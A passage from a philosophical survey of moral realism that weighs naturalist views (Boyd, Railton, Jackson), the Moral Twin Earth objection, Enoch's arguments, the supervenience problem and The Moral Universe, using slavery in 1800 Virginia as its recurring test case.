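A naturalist also has to answer Moore's open question argument. The usual reply draws on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's work on language in the 1970s. Someone in 1750 could use the word "water" perfectly well without knowing anything about hydrogen. If told that water is H2O, he could sensibly have doubted it, even though it was true. No definition links the two terms, and chemists had to discover that they name one substance.

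If moral words work like this, we can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good even if goodness and pleasure are the same property. Moore's argument then threatens only analytic naturalists, who think that moral claims mean the same as certain natural ones. Synthetic naturalists think that a moral word and a natural description can name the same property without being synonyms. Sturgeon thought that the property didn't need a second name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a naturalist who is asked which natural property goodness is may answer "goodness". That answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain what goodness is.

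The comparison with water removes an obstacle to naturalism but gives no evidence for it. Chemists can show what water is made of by splitting it in the laboratory, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show what goodness is. McPherson (2016), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism, Rationalism, and Non-Fundamental Epistemology*, takes this difficulty seriously but thinks naturalists can overcome it. When people agree on the facts and still disagree about a moral principle, it is unclear what further observation would settle the disagreement. Naturalists therefore need to explain what fixes the reference of moral words, in a way that leaves something to investigate.

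### Boyd: goods that sustain one another

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd treated goodness as a natural property rather like health. Nobody can see health directly. Rosy cheeks are a sign of it, but some healthy people are pale. We find out who is healthy by looking for the usual causes of health, such as good food, and its usual effects, such as energy and long life. The parts of health also support one another. For example, a strong heart makes exercise easier, and exercise strengthens the heart. Boyd called a property of this kind a homeostatic cluster. Its features tend to occur together because some help to maintain the others, or because an underlying process maintains them all.

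Boyd thought human goods form a cluster whose members support one another. People need food and medical care, but they also need love, friendship, shared work and some control over their own lives. People with friends are more likely to get help when they are ill, and good health makes it easier to keep friends. Mutual respect and democratic government help hold the cluster together. On Boyd's theory, an act, a policy or a character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or the arrangements that sustain them.

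Boyd also needed to explain why "good" refers to this cluster. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) quotes and criticises his account of reference. Roughly, the account is that a word refers to a kind of thing if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. Boyd says that water regulates the use of the word "water" because people can recognise easy examples, pass on what they learn and defer to experts. He thinks that the cluster of human goods regulates "good" in a similar way. If people try a practice, find that it makes them miserable and stop calling it good, their use of the word has moved closer to the truth.

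Slavery in 1800 broke up families and took away nearly all of a person's control over her life. It also undermined the arrangements that sustain human goods. Jefferson complained that planters' children watched their parents rage at slaves and learned to be tyrants. So on Boyd's theory slavery was wrong, and a planter who denied it had a false belief about the property that his own word "wrong" stood for. Most people in 1750 made a similar mistake about water, which they thought was an element.

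On this view, we can learn about right and wrong partly as doctors learn about health. A study of infant deaths on Jamaican sugar estates would be evidence about how bad slavery was. A sceptic will say the study proves nothing unless we already believe that infant deaths are bad. Boyd replied that scientists also rely on earlier theories to interpret their results, and that in both science and ethics our beliefs gain support together, by fitting one another and what we observe. This reply is fair if our starting beliefs are roughly right. But a planter who started from the belief that his slaves' needs hardly mattered could also have built a consistent but terrible theory.

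Boyd's theory also leaves it unclear why everyone's goods should count. The leading planters of Virginia had friends, leisure, libraries and self-government, and these goods sustained one another while slaves did the work that made them possible. Boyd can condemn this arrangement because he also counts the slaves' needs, but the fact that human goods cluster together does not show that he is right to do so.

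### Railton: what a better-informed self would want

In a 1986 article, Peter Railton made impartiality part of his account of what is right. He started with what is good for a single person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels terrible and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would be hard on his stomach. Railton imagines a fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids. On Railton's account, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie.

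Natural facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances determine what Lonnie-Plus would want. These facts can also explain what Lonnie does. If he happens to drink water and feels better, he will probably want water the next time he feels unwell. His desires then come to match his real interests, even if he never learns anything about dehydration. Railton wanted this kind of explanation because it answers Harman, who had doubted that moral facts explain anything.

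Railton defined rightness as what would be rational from a social point of view, one that gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. The view resembles utilitarianism, but he does not assume that people's interests consist in happiness. On his view, rightness also helps explain history, because a society that ignores the interests of some of its members gives them grounds for discontent, which makes it more prone to revolt.

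Defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were content. Even if that were true, on Railton's account it would not show that slavery was good for them. A woman brought up to expect nothing else might never have longed for freedom, but a version of her who knew what a free life was like would have wanted one for her. If we give equal weight to the interests of the roughly 350,000 people enslaved in Virginia in 1800, the profits and comforts of their owners cannot plausibly justify slavery. The slaves of the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791, and Gabriel planned a revolt in 1800, which partly fits Railton's explanation. But slavery lasted in Virginia until the Civil War. When one side has the guns, injustice may cause discontent for a very long time without bringing down the society responsible for it.

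According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of the fully informed adviser worry that a person who knew everything might be suicidally depressed or mad, and would be a poor judge of what is good for anyone. Others doubt that such a person is possible, since someone who knows everything cannot know what it is like to be ignorant. Railton can answer the first worry. He thought that Lonnie-Plus recommends water because Lonnie already has an interest in drinking it, so her advice is not what makes it good for him. This also brings Railton closer to Shafer-Landau's strict definition of realism, which excludes facts that depend on a hypothetical person's endorsement. But Railton still needs to explain what does make water good for Lonnie.

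### Jackson's definition of moral words

Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), defended the analytic naturalism that Moore had attacked. He proposed to collect everything we would accept about morality on reflection, such as that we have reason to pursue what is good, then replace each moral word with a variable and look for the natural properties that make all the resulting sentences true together. On this theory "wrong" means, roughly, the property that fills the role those sentences give to wrongness. Jackson wanted to use the "mature" opinions that people would reach after removing inconsistencies and arguing out their differences, rather than our present ones. This lets him explain why Moore's question seems open, since nobody yet knows what mature opinion will include. A planter and an abolitionist could therefore mean the same by "wrong" and disagree about slavery,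 because neither knew what mature opinion would be. Jackson concedes that his theory leads to relativism if people never reach agreement. His theory also faces a problem if people someday agree that slavery was fine. He could call their opinion immature, but if his reason was that it was morally mistaken, he would be using the moral words he had set out to define.

Jackson also had a more direct argument for naturalism. By supervenience, any act exactly like a given wrong act in its natural features must be wrong too. We could in principle list the natural features of every possible wrong act, and an act would then have to be wrong if and only if it matched an entry on the list. Jackson thought that properties which necessarily go together are the same property, so wrongness is the property of matching an entry on the list. Critics reply that having three sides and having three angles seem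 to be different properties, even though every triangle must have both.

### Moral Twin Earth

The most influential objection to Cornell realism adapts Putnam's 1975 thought experiment about an imaginary planet, Twin Earth. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but is made of something else, XYZ. The people there call it "water". If a visiting chemist from Earth says "This isn't water" and a local says "This is water", they are both right. The word means something different on each planet because a different liquid has regulated its use there, so the two speakers don't really disagree about the liquid.

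In 1991 and 1992, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons described Moral Twin Earth, where people use the words "right" and "good" for the same purposes as people on Earth, to evaluate acts and people and to decide what to do. But different properties regulate the use of these words on the two planets. On Earth the property is consequentialist, concerning the results of acts, and on Moral Twin Earth it is deontological, concerning duties. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* gives maximising net happiness as an example of the first and passing Kant's categorical imperative test, which asks whether you can will that everyone act as you do, as an example of the second.

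Suppose that a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a healthy man for his organs, and that this really would produce the most happiness. An Earthling says that it would be right, and a Twin Earthling says that it would not. Horgan and Timmons then argue roughly as follows:

1. If words refer to whatever regulates their use, "right" refers to maximising happiness on Earth and to passing Kant's test on Moral Twin Earth.
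2. In that case both speakers are correct, and they disagree no more than the two people at the river do.
3. But they do disagree. Each of them thinks that the other is mistaken about what the surgeon may do.
4. So moral words do not refer to whatever regulates their use.

The third step depends on our intuitions about the case. Horgan and Timmons support it by imagining that two such peoples meet, learn each other's languages and live together. The two peoples would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morals. Horgan and Timmons also give a real example, a dispute between Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought that government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Both were well informed and had thought hard about the question. Their standards may have differed so much that different properties regulated their use of "wrong", but it is hard to believe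 that this would mean they weren't disagreeing about welfare.

The objection matters for the sentence about slavery. Suppose that breaking the law or forgetting one's station regulated the use of "wrong" among Virginian planters, while frustrating human needs regulated it among Philadelphia Quakers. Then the planter who said "Slavery is not wrong" and the Quaker who said it was wrong both spoke the truth. A naturalist who set out to show that the planter was mistaken would end up a relativist.

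Horgan and Timmons claim, in words quoted in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, that this undercuts not only Boyd's view but "virtually any metaphysically naturalist version of moral realism". In 1993, Railton explored the idea that a word like "rational" has a job description and refers to whatever property fits it. If the job description for "right" includes one people's whole moral theory, a people with a different theory cannot disagree with them. If it includes only what everyone accepts, such as that we ought not to do what is wrong, too many properties fit it and "right" has no definite reference. Jackson faces much the same choice if people never come to agree.

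### Do the two peoples have to disagree?

Some philosophers would accept that the two peoples do not contradict each other, a response discussed in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014). They can point out that the two peoples would still be in conflict, because a Twin Earthling would try to stop the surgeon. But Stevenson explained moral disagreement in the same way, as a clash of attitudes, without appealing to moral facts. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a further problem. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know what is right in both our sense and theirs, and would still have to decide which to act on. If both peoples' facts are equally real, it is hard to see how the facts could settle that choice.

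Another reply uses David Lewis's idea of reference magnetism, that properties marking real similarities between things are easier to refer to than contrived ones. On this view, that is why "green" means green and not green-until-2100-and-blue-afterwards, although both fit our past use of the word equally well. In 2016, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth. If one moral property is much easier to refer to than its rivals, both peoples may be talking about it despite their different habits. In that case they disagree about the surgeon, and at least one of them is wrong.

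This reply keeps both the disagreement and the realism, but its defenders have to explain what makes the moral property so easy to refer to. Physicists would not regard maximising happiness or passing Kant's test as a basic property of anything. If the answer is that rightness marks its own important division in reality, the view begins to resemble Moore's. The defenders also have to accept that a whole people might be wrong about most of what they call right, because the property they are referring to is not the one that guides them.

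Dowell (2014, published in 2016) argues in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* that our intuitions about the case tell us nothing about what moral words mean. In Putnam's case we decide whether our own word "water" applies to XYZ, but in the moral case we have to judge whether a word in a language that nobody speaks means the same as one of ours. Dowell sees no reason to think that English speakers are good at this. Someone can talk about elms competently without being able to say which words in every imaginary language would mean "elm".

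Dowell supports this with research on how children learn to speak. By the end of high school, the average child knows sixty thousand words, and has learned many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel and expect to find it in baths and sippy cups. She can ask for water and get it, although her methods wouldn't distinguish it from a similar liquid on another planet. Children also learn moral words early, and Dowell thinks it implausible that they thereby acquire the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch.

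Dowell's argument gives us good reason not to treat the intuition as decisive. Horgan and Timmons themselves treat it only as evidence that could be outweighed, like a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. But her argument doesn't apply so easily to translation between real languages. Translators have to decide which foreign words mean "wrong", and they seem to pay attention to how people use a word to blame and forbid, even when those people forbid different things. If that is how competent translators work, Horgan and Timmons have some evidence that doesn't depend on an imaginary planet. Dowell's argument also cannot establish that the planter and the Quaker were talking about the same property, which a naturalist who relies on causal regulation still has to show.

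### Can a natural fact tell anyone what to do?

Suppose Boyd or Railton is right about what wrongness is. A planter could still accept every finding about how slavery frustrates human needs and ask why he should care. Many philosophers conclude that naturalists leave out the categorical reason that wrongness is supposed to give him, one that applies whatever he wants. No fact of the kind that scientists study seems able to give him such a reason. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon have both pressed versions of this objection, arguing that science describes how things are, whereas moral facts concern what matters or what we have reason to do. Enoch says that natural and normative properties are "just too different" to be the same.

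Some naturalists answer that reasons are natural facts too. Mark Schroeder holds that, roughly, you have a reason to do something if it would promote the satisfaction of one of your desires. He also explains why reasons seem unlike anything natural. We can define other normative words in terms of reasons, but no definition links "reason" to the words of science, so normative and scientific claims seem unconnected even if they concern the same facts. This explanation is reasonable, though Enoch's view explains the appearance just as well. But if reasons depend on desires, it is not obvious that every planter had a reason to free his slaves.

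Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), looked for authority in human nature instead. An oak without deep roots is a defective oak, and a wolf that does not join in the hunt is a defective wolf. Human beings also live by cooperating, so Foot thought that a cruel or unjust person is defective in a similar sense. But a planter could ask why he should mind being defective by that standard. He could add that war, and sympathy only for one's family and friends, have been as characteristic of human life as justice. Foot's followers reply that the human way of life is to act on good reasons, and that cruelty is not reasonable. The reply may be correct, but it assumes we already know which reasons are good, and we cannot learn that from biology.

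Railton answers that morality may not need this kind of authority. He thinks a person's reasons for action come from that person's own interests. Doing right means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, so it can conflict with one's own, and then a person who does not care about morality may have no reason to do it. Railton admits that this departs from what many people mean by "wrong". He offers a reforming definition, which keeps the useful part of an idea and drops the part that corresponds to nothing in the world.

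Joyce objects that we cannot drop authority over everyone from the concept of wrongness, because it is as essential to wrongness as magical powers are to witches. Naturalists can answer that "wrong" is more like "atom", which comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut. Physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms.

Reforming naturalists also point out that most people have reasons to do what is right. They care about other people, they want to be able to justify themselves, and they live among others who will blame them if they behave badly. Many planters in 1800 had some reason of this kind to free their slaves, and almost all had reason to fear a revolt. If a planter cared about nobody else and was sure to die rich and safe, Railton can say that his slaveholding was wrong and that the slaves had every reason to resist him, but not that he had any reason to stop.

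## From 2003: moral facts as a basic part of reality

Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch think that even this planter had a reason to stop, and that no science could have discovered it. Both are robust realists, who think the world contains moral facts in addition to the facts that scientists study. Shafer-Landau defended this view in *Moral Realism* (2003) and Enoch in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011).

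Their view is close to Moore's, which Mackie could still dismiss as an extravagance in 1977. In *Robust Ethics*, a review of a 2014 book by Erik Wielenberg, Cuneo writes that twenty-five years earlier nobody would have predicted that robust realism would become the liveliest research programme in metaethics. It probably did so partly because philosophers were disappointed with naturalism. Boyd and Railton had shown in detail how moral facts might fit into a scientific picture, but many philosophers thought the result left out morality's authority.

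In *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, McPherson (2011) divides the view into two claims. The first is that some things have moral properties. The second is that these properties are of their own kind, neither reducible to other properties nor continuous with them. The second claim excludes Boyd's view as well as hedonism. Boyd did not reduce goodness to any other property, but he explained it by causes and feedback, much as a biologist might explain health.

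Robust realists face problems that naturalists avoid. Suikkanen points out, for example, that nobody has ever been in causal contact with a non-natural property, so robust realists cannot use Boyd's explanation of what the word "wrong" stands for. Given such problems, they need a positive reason to believe in non-natural properties, and Enoch offers two arguments.

### What deliberation cannot do without

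Suppose a young Virginian inherits twenty slaves in 1800 and has to decide whether to free them. His position is unlike that of a shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup, who can just pick one. The heir wants to know what he has most reason to do. He assumes that the question has an answer, and that he will not make an answer correct by choosing it. Enoch thinks that everyone who deliberates makes this assumption. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the argument that Enoch builds on it, which runs roughly as follows:

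1. If a project is one that we cannot rationally give up, and something is indispensable to that project, then we are justified in believing that the thing exists.
2. Deliberating about what to do is such a project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths, meaning truths about what we have reason to do that are not natural facts under another name, are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

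Here, a thing is "indispensable" to a project if removing it would destroy or greatly reduce our reason to take part in it. Enoch thinks the heir would have little reason to lie awake over his decision if he believed that nothing really counted for or against it.

The argument is modelled on a familiar one from science. Physicists believe in electrons because their best explanations need them. But any defence of inferring that the best explanation is true would probably have to rely on the same kind of inference. Enoch and Joshua Schechter answer that we are still justified in using a basic method of forming beliefs if we have no hope of succeeding by any other method in a project we cannot rationally give up. Explaining the world is such a project, and Enoch asks his opponents why deliberation should be treated worse. If they have no answer, he also has a reply to Harman, because we could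 be justified in believing in wrongness even if it explained nothing that we observe.

Some critics attack the third premise. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, agree that a person who deliberates is looking for an answer he cannot just make up. But he could be asking which option would produce the most happiness, and the answer to that doesn't depend on his attitudes. An expressivist can say that the heir's attitudes explain why he treats happiness as the test, even though the test itself doesn't refer to them. Enoch replies that deliberation loses much of its appeal once we think that what matters depends on us. Some people do feel this, though it is hard to say whether the feeling is more than a mood.

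Worsnip's objection to the first premise seems more damaging, because it meets Enoch's challenge to say how the two cases differ. Physicists move from "our best explanation needs electrons" to "there are electrons", and making such inferences is part of explaining things. When the heir deliberates, he thinks about his debts, his neighbours and the people he owns, and makes no such inference. Only a philosopher moves from "deliberation needs normative truths" to "there are normative truths", and a philosopher could stop doing so and still decide what to do just as well. So Enoch and Schechter's defence of inference to the best explanation does not extend to Enoch's own inference, even if everything they say about science is right.

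The heir certainly needs ordinary moral reasoning, but that isn't how anyone gets from the needs of deliberation to a conclusion about what exists. So a defender can't claim it as the relevant method.

A simpler worry is that the world need not supply what deliberation requires. Deliberation may require free will, for example, and we may not have it. In *Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's book, Sepielli says that Enoch gives no reason to think the world is "deliberation-friendly". An ethics handout, *Robust realism* (2026), adds that successful predictions confirm scientific theories, while deliberation has no comparable record. Enoch can reply that anyone who cites the record of science to show that the world suits our explanations is already using the kind of reasoning that needs justifying.

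Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to repair the argument by starting from inquiry. She argues that creatures like us must believe in robust normative facts to inquire successfully, and that this belief is therefore justified. Inquiry is a more promising place to start than deciding what to do, because it is more closely connected with truth. But an opponent can still ask why naturalist facts about evidence would not be enough for successful inquiry.

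### When to toss a coin

Enoch's other argument is about how to settle conflicts. Suppose two friends have agreed to spend the evening together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film. They should toss a coin or take turns. If one insists on his own choice, he treats his wishes as more important than his friend's.

Now suppose they have to defuse a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, and the other thinks they should cut the blue one, which would kill them both. Tossing a coin would be mad, and the first friend may insist on the red wire.

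Moral conflicts seem more like the second case. In one of Enoch's examples, two researchers can do an experiment on animals in either of two ways. One method causes severe suffering and is slightly cheaper. The researcher who objects to the suffering need not agree to toss a coin. Enoch's argument is this:

1. If moral judgements are only preferences, then moral conflicts are only conflicts of preference.
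2. People ought to settle conflicts of mere preference impartially, and it is wrong for either side to insist on getting its way.
3. So if moral judgements are only preferences, it is wrong to insist on getting one's way in a moral conflict.
4. But it is often right to stand one's ground in a moral conflict.
5. So moral judgements are not only preferences.

Enoch grants that hardly anyone thinks moral judgements are like a preference for tennis. He argues that more sophisticated theories have the same problem as this view if they make moral facts depend on our attitudes.

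Björnsson and Francén Olinder deny this, and their explanation is the best reply to the argument. Someone who judges an act right already thinks that it takes proper account of what everyone involved wants and needs, whereas someone with a mere preference has made no such judgement. A non-cognitivist can add that moral attitudes help people to cooperate, partly by settling what to do when their preferences clash. They could not do this if people treated them as just more preferences to be weighed. So a non-cognitivist can explain, without moral facts, why we toss a coin to settle disagreements about films but not about cruelty.

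Sepielli suggests another explanation. Suppose two people find a stray dog, and one wants to look for its owner while the other wants to torture it. The dog has interests too, so an impartial solution favours the dog. Enoch would answer that this still treats the torturer's wish as a reason that is outweighed, when it is no reason at all. Sepielli replies that we can care impartially about people without giving any weight to their offensive tastes. Sepielli's explanation fits slavery well. Tossing a coin between a planter and a Quaker to decide the fate of the planter's slaves would not have been impartial, since it would have left out the people with most at stake.

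Even if Enoch is right about conflicts, he has shown only that morality is objective, which Railton could accept. Enoch's first argument, if it works, establishes irreducible truths about reasons in general, but not necessarily about morality. He thinks the two arguments together support robust realism about morality but don't entail it. To rule out naturalism, he relies on his "just too different" intuition, and Björnsson and Francén Olinder object that this intuition is his only basis for rejecting naturalist reductions.

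### Two identical thefts

The intuition that moral properties are very different from natural ones creates the best-known difficulty for robust realists. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Supervenience of the Normative and the Autonomy of Essence*, describe a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Suppose a second theft is exactly like the first in every non-moral way: the manager takes the same amount by the same method from a client who trusted him just as much, and spends it on the same things, with the same effects for ever afterwards. It seems impossible that the first theft was wrong and the second was not. The second act might have been permissible if the client had secretly told the manager to keep the money, but then the two cases would not have been alike.

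The general principle is supervenience, which Sturgeon and Jackson also relied on. In its strong form, if anything has a moral property, then it also has some non-moral property such that, necessarily, whatever has that non-moral property has the moral one too. Philosophers write this in modal notation, the logic of what is possible and necessary:

□∀F∀x [Fx → ∃G (Gx ∧ □∀y (Gy → Fy))]

F stands for any moral property and G for a non-moral one. The box means "in every possible world", ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is some", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". In the example, F is wrongness and G is a very long description of the first theft, including the client's trust and the lack of permission. The second box means that in every possible world, anything that fits that description is wrong.

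Simon Blackburn was the first to turn supervenience into an objection to realism. He found it puzzling that we are certain that some non-moral facts fix the moral ones when we are so unsure which non-moral facts do so. McPherson doubts that this is puzzling, because we can reach the general principle from many uncontroversial cases such as the theft. He offers a different argument:

1. Moral properties supervene on non-moral ones.
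2. Robust realists have to treat this as a brute necessary connection between two deeply different kinds of property. A brute connection is one that calls for an explanation and has none.
3. Accepting such connections counts significantly against a theory.
4. So supervenience counts significantly against robust realism.

Colours and shapes make the third premise easier to accept. Redness and squareness are different sorts of property, so we expect every combination to be possible: things that are red and square, red only, square only, or neither. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, but that is because scarlet is a way of being red. If wrongness is as different from natural properties as redness is from squareness, there should be a possible theft just like the bank manager's that isn't wrong. Robust realists agree that there is no such possible theft, so they have to explain why.

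Naturalists can easily explain why two acts with all the same natural properties cannot differ in wrongness, because they hold that wrongness is itself a natural property.

According to *A critical examination of a non-naturalist's explanation of moral supervenience*, Shafer-Landau answers that natural properties wholly constitute moral ones without being identical to them. He compares this to some theories of mind, on which brain states make up a person's pain without being identical to it. This explains why wrongness cannot vary unless the natural properties do, but a critic will ask why these natural properties must constitute wrongness and not rightness. If nothing explains that, the account has only replaced one unexplained connection between natural and moral properties with another.

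Wielenberg accepts that the connection between natural and moral properties is brute. He says that natural properties make acts wrong and that nothing further explains this. He adds that McPherson's third premise, that accepting brute connections makes it reasonable to reject a theory, faces a problem by its own standard. The premise itself connects two different properties, what a theory contains and what we have reason to do. But this reply works only against critics who think that facts about reasons are of their own kind, so a naturalist about reasons can still accept the premise.

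### Leary's hybrids and Rosen's weaker necessity

Stephanie Leary proposed a more ambitious explanation in 2017. It relies on essences, where a thing's essence is what it is at its core. She thinks there are two kinds of normative property, pure and hybrid. The essence of a pure one, such as being good to some extent, does not specify which natural things have it. The essence of a hybrid one links it to both natural and purely normative properties. Courage, for example, might be a hybrid. It might be part of what courage is that anyone who faces danger to protect others is courageous, and that anyone courageous is good to some extent. Leary compares hybrids to double-sided tape, because they join the natural to the purely normative. If every case of goodness or wrongness comes about through some hybrid, then hybrids explain supervenience.

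Leary thinks that asking why courage has this essence is like asking what caused two and two to make four. In her view, facts about essences are the sort of fact that could not have a further explanation, rather than facts that happen to lack one. So she denies that they are brute in McPherson's sense.

McPherson and Plunkett reply that a claim about essence can be a perfect explanation even if we have no reason to believe it. For example, if hating broccoli were part of George's essence, that would fully explain why he hates it, but nobody should accept that it is. They think we have little evidence for hybrid properties apart from their usefulness to non-naturalists. Leary also needs enough of these properties to cover every case of goodness and wrongness, and none that would make the same act both good and not good. Teemu Toppinen goes further in *Essentially grounded non-naturalism and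 normative supervenience* (2017), arguing that no hybrid properties exist.

This criticism is persuasive for properties that philosophers have made up for the purpose. It is less persuasive for courage and cruelty, since many people would say, before hearing any theory, that being bad is part of being cruel. But a critic can say that causing pain for amusement is distinct from its badness, and that the word "cruel" merely combines the two.

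Gideon Rosen instead rejects the principle. McPherson and Plunkett quote a 2020 paper in which he calls supervenience "the least controversial thesis in metaethics", though he wrote the paper to undermine it. Vogelmann (2023) reports in *Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality* that Rosen is sympathetic to non-naturalism but thinks it is incompatible with the strong form of supervenience. He therefore gives up the claim that the connection holds in every possible world. He thinks it holds with a weaker normative necessity. Roughly, the basic moral laws would have been the same however the natural facts had turned out, but they are not the same in every possible world.

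On this view, slavery would still have been wrong if Virginia had grown wheat instead of tobacco, or if everyone there had approved of it. But the view also implies that there is a possible world that matches ours in every non-moral respect and in which holding slaves in 1800 was permissible, because different moral laws hold there. Most people will find this very hard to believe. Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that we have to put up with arbitrary facts in physics but cannot admit them in our judgements of right and wrong. Rosen can say that this world is too remote to affect anything we do, but a robust realist who follows him still has to accept that doing exactly what the planters did might have been permissible.

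### *The Moral Universe*

Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2024) give the fullest recent statement of robust realism in *The Moral Universe*. They start from things people accept about morality before doing any theory, such as that its demands don't depend on a person's whims. Then they try to build a theory that fits and explains these data. They don't try to refute rival theories or conclude which theory is best. They think philosophers should compare theories only after working out each one in its strongest form.

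They also reject thin definitions of realism such as Sayre-McCord's, arguing that we may learn little about a kind from the least a thing needs to belong to it. In clear examples of realists, such as Plato, Samuel Clarke and the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price, they found a stronger conviction that morality is objectively authoritative, meaning that people did not create its standards and that those standards deserve our allegiance. They therefore define a realist as someone who holds that moral facts are stance-independent and give people strong reasons whatever those people want.

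This definition has the merit of describing what most realists hoped to defend. It is also close to what Mackie said did not exist, so it requires a realist to accept more. Someone who agrees with Railton that slavery was wrong, but thinks that a selfish planter may have had no reason to stop, would no longer count as a realist.

### Moral fixed points

Bengson and colleagues think that some moral truths hold necessarily, and they call these truths fixed points. Examples are that it is wrong to torture innocent people for fun, that it is wrong to harm others simply because of how they look, and that parents must protect their children from lethal danger.

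They explain such truths in terms of essence. Nothing makes a triangle have three sides, since having three sides is part of what a triangle is. Likewise, they think being wrong is part of what torturing someone for fun is. Such an act is therefore wrong in every possible world, whatever anyone thinks of it. They hope this explains both supervenience and stance-independence.

They also hold that the fixed points are conceptual truths, which belong to the concepts involved somewhat as being unmarried belongs to the concept of a bachelor. An error theorist who says that torture for fun isn't wrong must then have a defective grasp of the concept of torture or of wrongness. Daan Evers and Bart Streumer rejected an earlier version of this claim in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, arguing that error theorists are not conceptually deficient. It is hard to believe that Mackie, who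 used the word "wrong" as competently as anyone and wrote half a book about how to act, did not understand it.

An error theorist can also say that a conceptual truth need not imply that anything exists, as the case of witches shows. He can agree that torture for fun is wrong if anything is, and still deny that anything is wrong. Bengson and colleagues can answer that their claim is about the act as well as the concept, and that acts of torture do exist. But the error theorist disputes that such acts are wrong by nature. Bengson and colleagues' explanation, though illuminating to people who already accept that they are, gives doubters little reason to change their minds.

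Matt Bedke raised a question about these explanations in the title of a paper, "Moral Essence: A God of the Gaps?", listed in Harvard University's *Exploring The Moral Universe* (2025), the programme of an October workshop on the book. A "God of the gaps" is a God brought in to explain whatever science has not yet explained. McPherson and Plunkett made a similar comparison in their criticism of Leary, to some philosophers who thought that mind and body were separate and said that God keeps the two in step by constantly adjusting them. That explanation helps only if we have independent grounds to believe in such a God.

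The worry also applies to *The Moral Universe*. An act of torture can be described without moral words, as ropes, burns, screams and laughter, and the difficulty is to explain why every event that fits this description must belong to a type of act that is wrong by nature. If Bengson and colleagues say that this is necessary but has no further explanation, they accept the kind of necessary connection McPherson objects to. They can avoid this by saying that the event was never wholly non-moral, because moral or other normative features are part of the nature of human acts. They call a view of this sort "Enchantment". But then moral facts are no longer so different from everything else, and that difference was the reason for being a non-naturalist.

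### Why the planter should care

*The Moral Universe* begins its account of moral authority with worth. Bengson and colleagues hold that some things, such as a person's well-being, have moral worth, and that some ways of treating them befit this worth while others do not. A planter who sells a woman's children treats her and them in an unbefitting way. Whether the treatment is unbefitting depends on what they are and what he does to them, not on his desires. So he has a categorical reason not to sell the children, one that holds even if he wants nothing but money. On their view the reason is also excellent, which roughly means that it is very strong.

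They connect the strength of moral reasons with blame. Shafer-Landau had defended categorical reasons in this way in 2009, with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The planter deserves blame for selling the children, even if nothing he cared about told against it.
2. Nobody deserves blame for an act unless he had a good reason not to do it.
3. So the planter had a good reason not to sell them, whatever he cared about.

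This is probably the best argument robust realists have against Railton's concession, because most of us are surer that the planter was to blame than of any theory of reasons. Railton could deny the second premise and say that we blame the planter for his cruelty and indifference, whether or not he had any reason to be different. Mackie could say that people blame such men but that nobody objectively deserves blame.

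Even if the planter had this reason, he might ask why a non-natural fact should matter to him. *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* gives a good answer. According to non-naturalists, the planter ought to respond to the woman's grief, and the non-natural fact is that her grief is a reason for him to respond. They don't ask him to care about a property unconnected to anything anyone can see or feel, which would indeed be odd.

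Cuneo, one of the three authors, illustrated the problem of authority in his review of Wielenberg. Every system of rules gives its own kind of reasons, such as chess reasons or Mafioso reasons, and we can ask whether we have any reason to act on them. If moral reasons were just another kind, we could ask the same about them. The appeal to worth is an attempt to show that moral reasons are different.

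Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a version of this question against another realist, Timothy Williamson. Clarke-Doane thinks that if claims about what we ought to do state facts, we can know all those facts and still have to decide what to do. The difficulty seems to apply to *The Moral Universe* too, since a planter could agree that selling the children is unbefitting and still sell them. Bengson and colleagues can say that the planter would be acting against the best reasons there are, and that no theory can make his decision for him. Clarke-Doane would probably agree with the second point, but he would take it to show that moral facts matter less to practical questions than realists suppose.

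### Slavery and the six commitments

Robust realists think slaveholding was wrong in 1800, regardless of the planters' approval, because it treated people as property and nothing about those people made that fitting. They therefore keep in full the naive view's fourth commitment, that moral qualities give everyone categorical reasons, and they support it with the arguments about worth and blame.

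These views also keep much of naive realism. Moore and Enoch count wrongness among the facts but say little about how it belongs to an act. Bengson and colleagues think that some acts are wrong by their nature, which is nearly what the naive realist meant when she compared wrongness to the shape of a stone. Unlike her, they offer a theory of how this could be so.

They do not think that moral qualities motivate everyone who detects them. Bengson and colleagues say that the moral order is not irresistible and that many people have ignored it. Jefferson is therefore no puzzle for them. He could have known that slavery was wrong and still kept his slaves.

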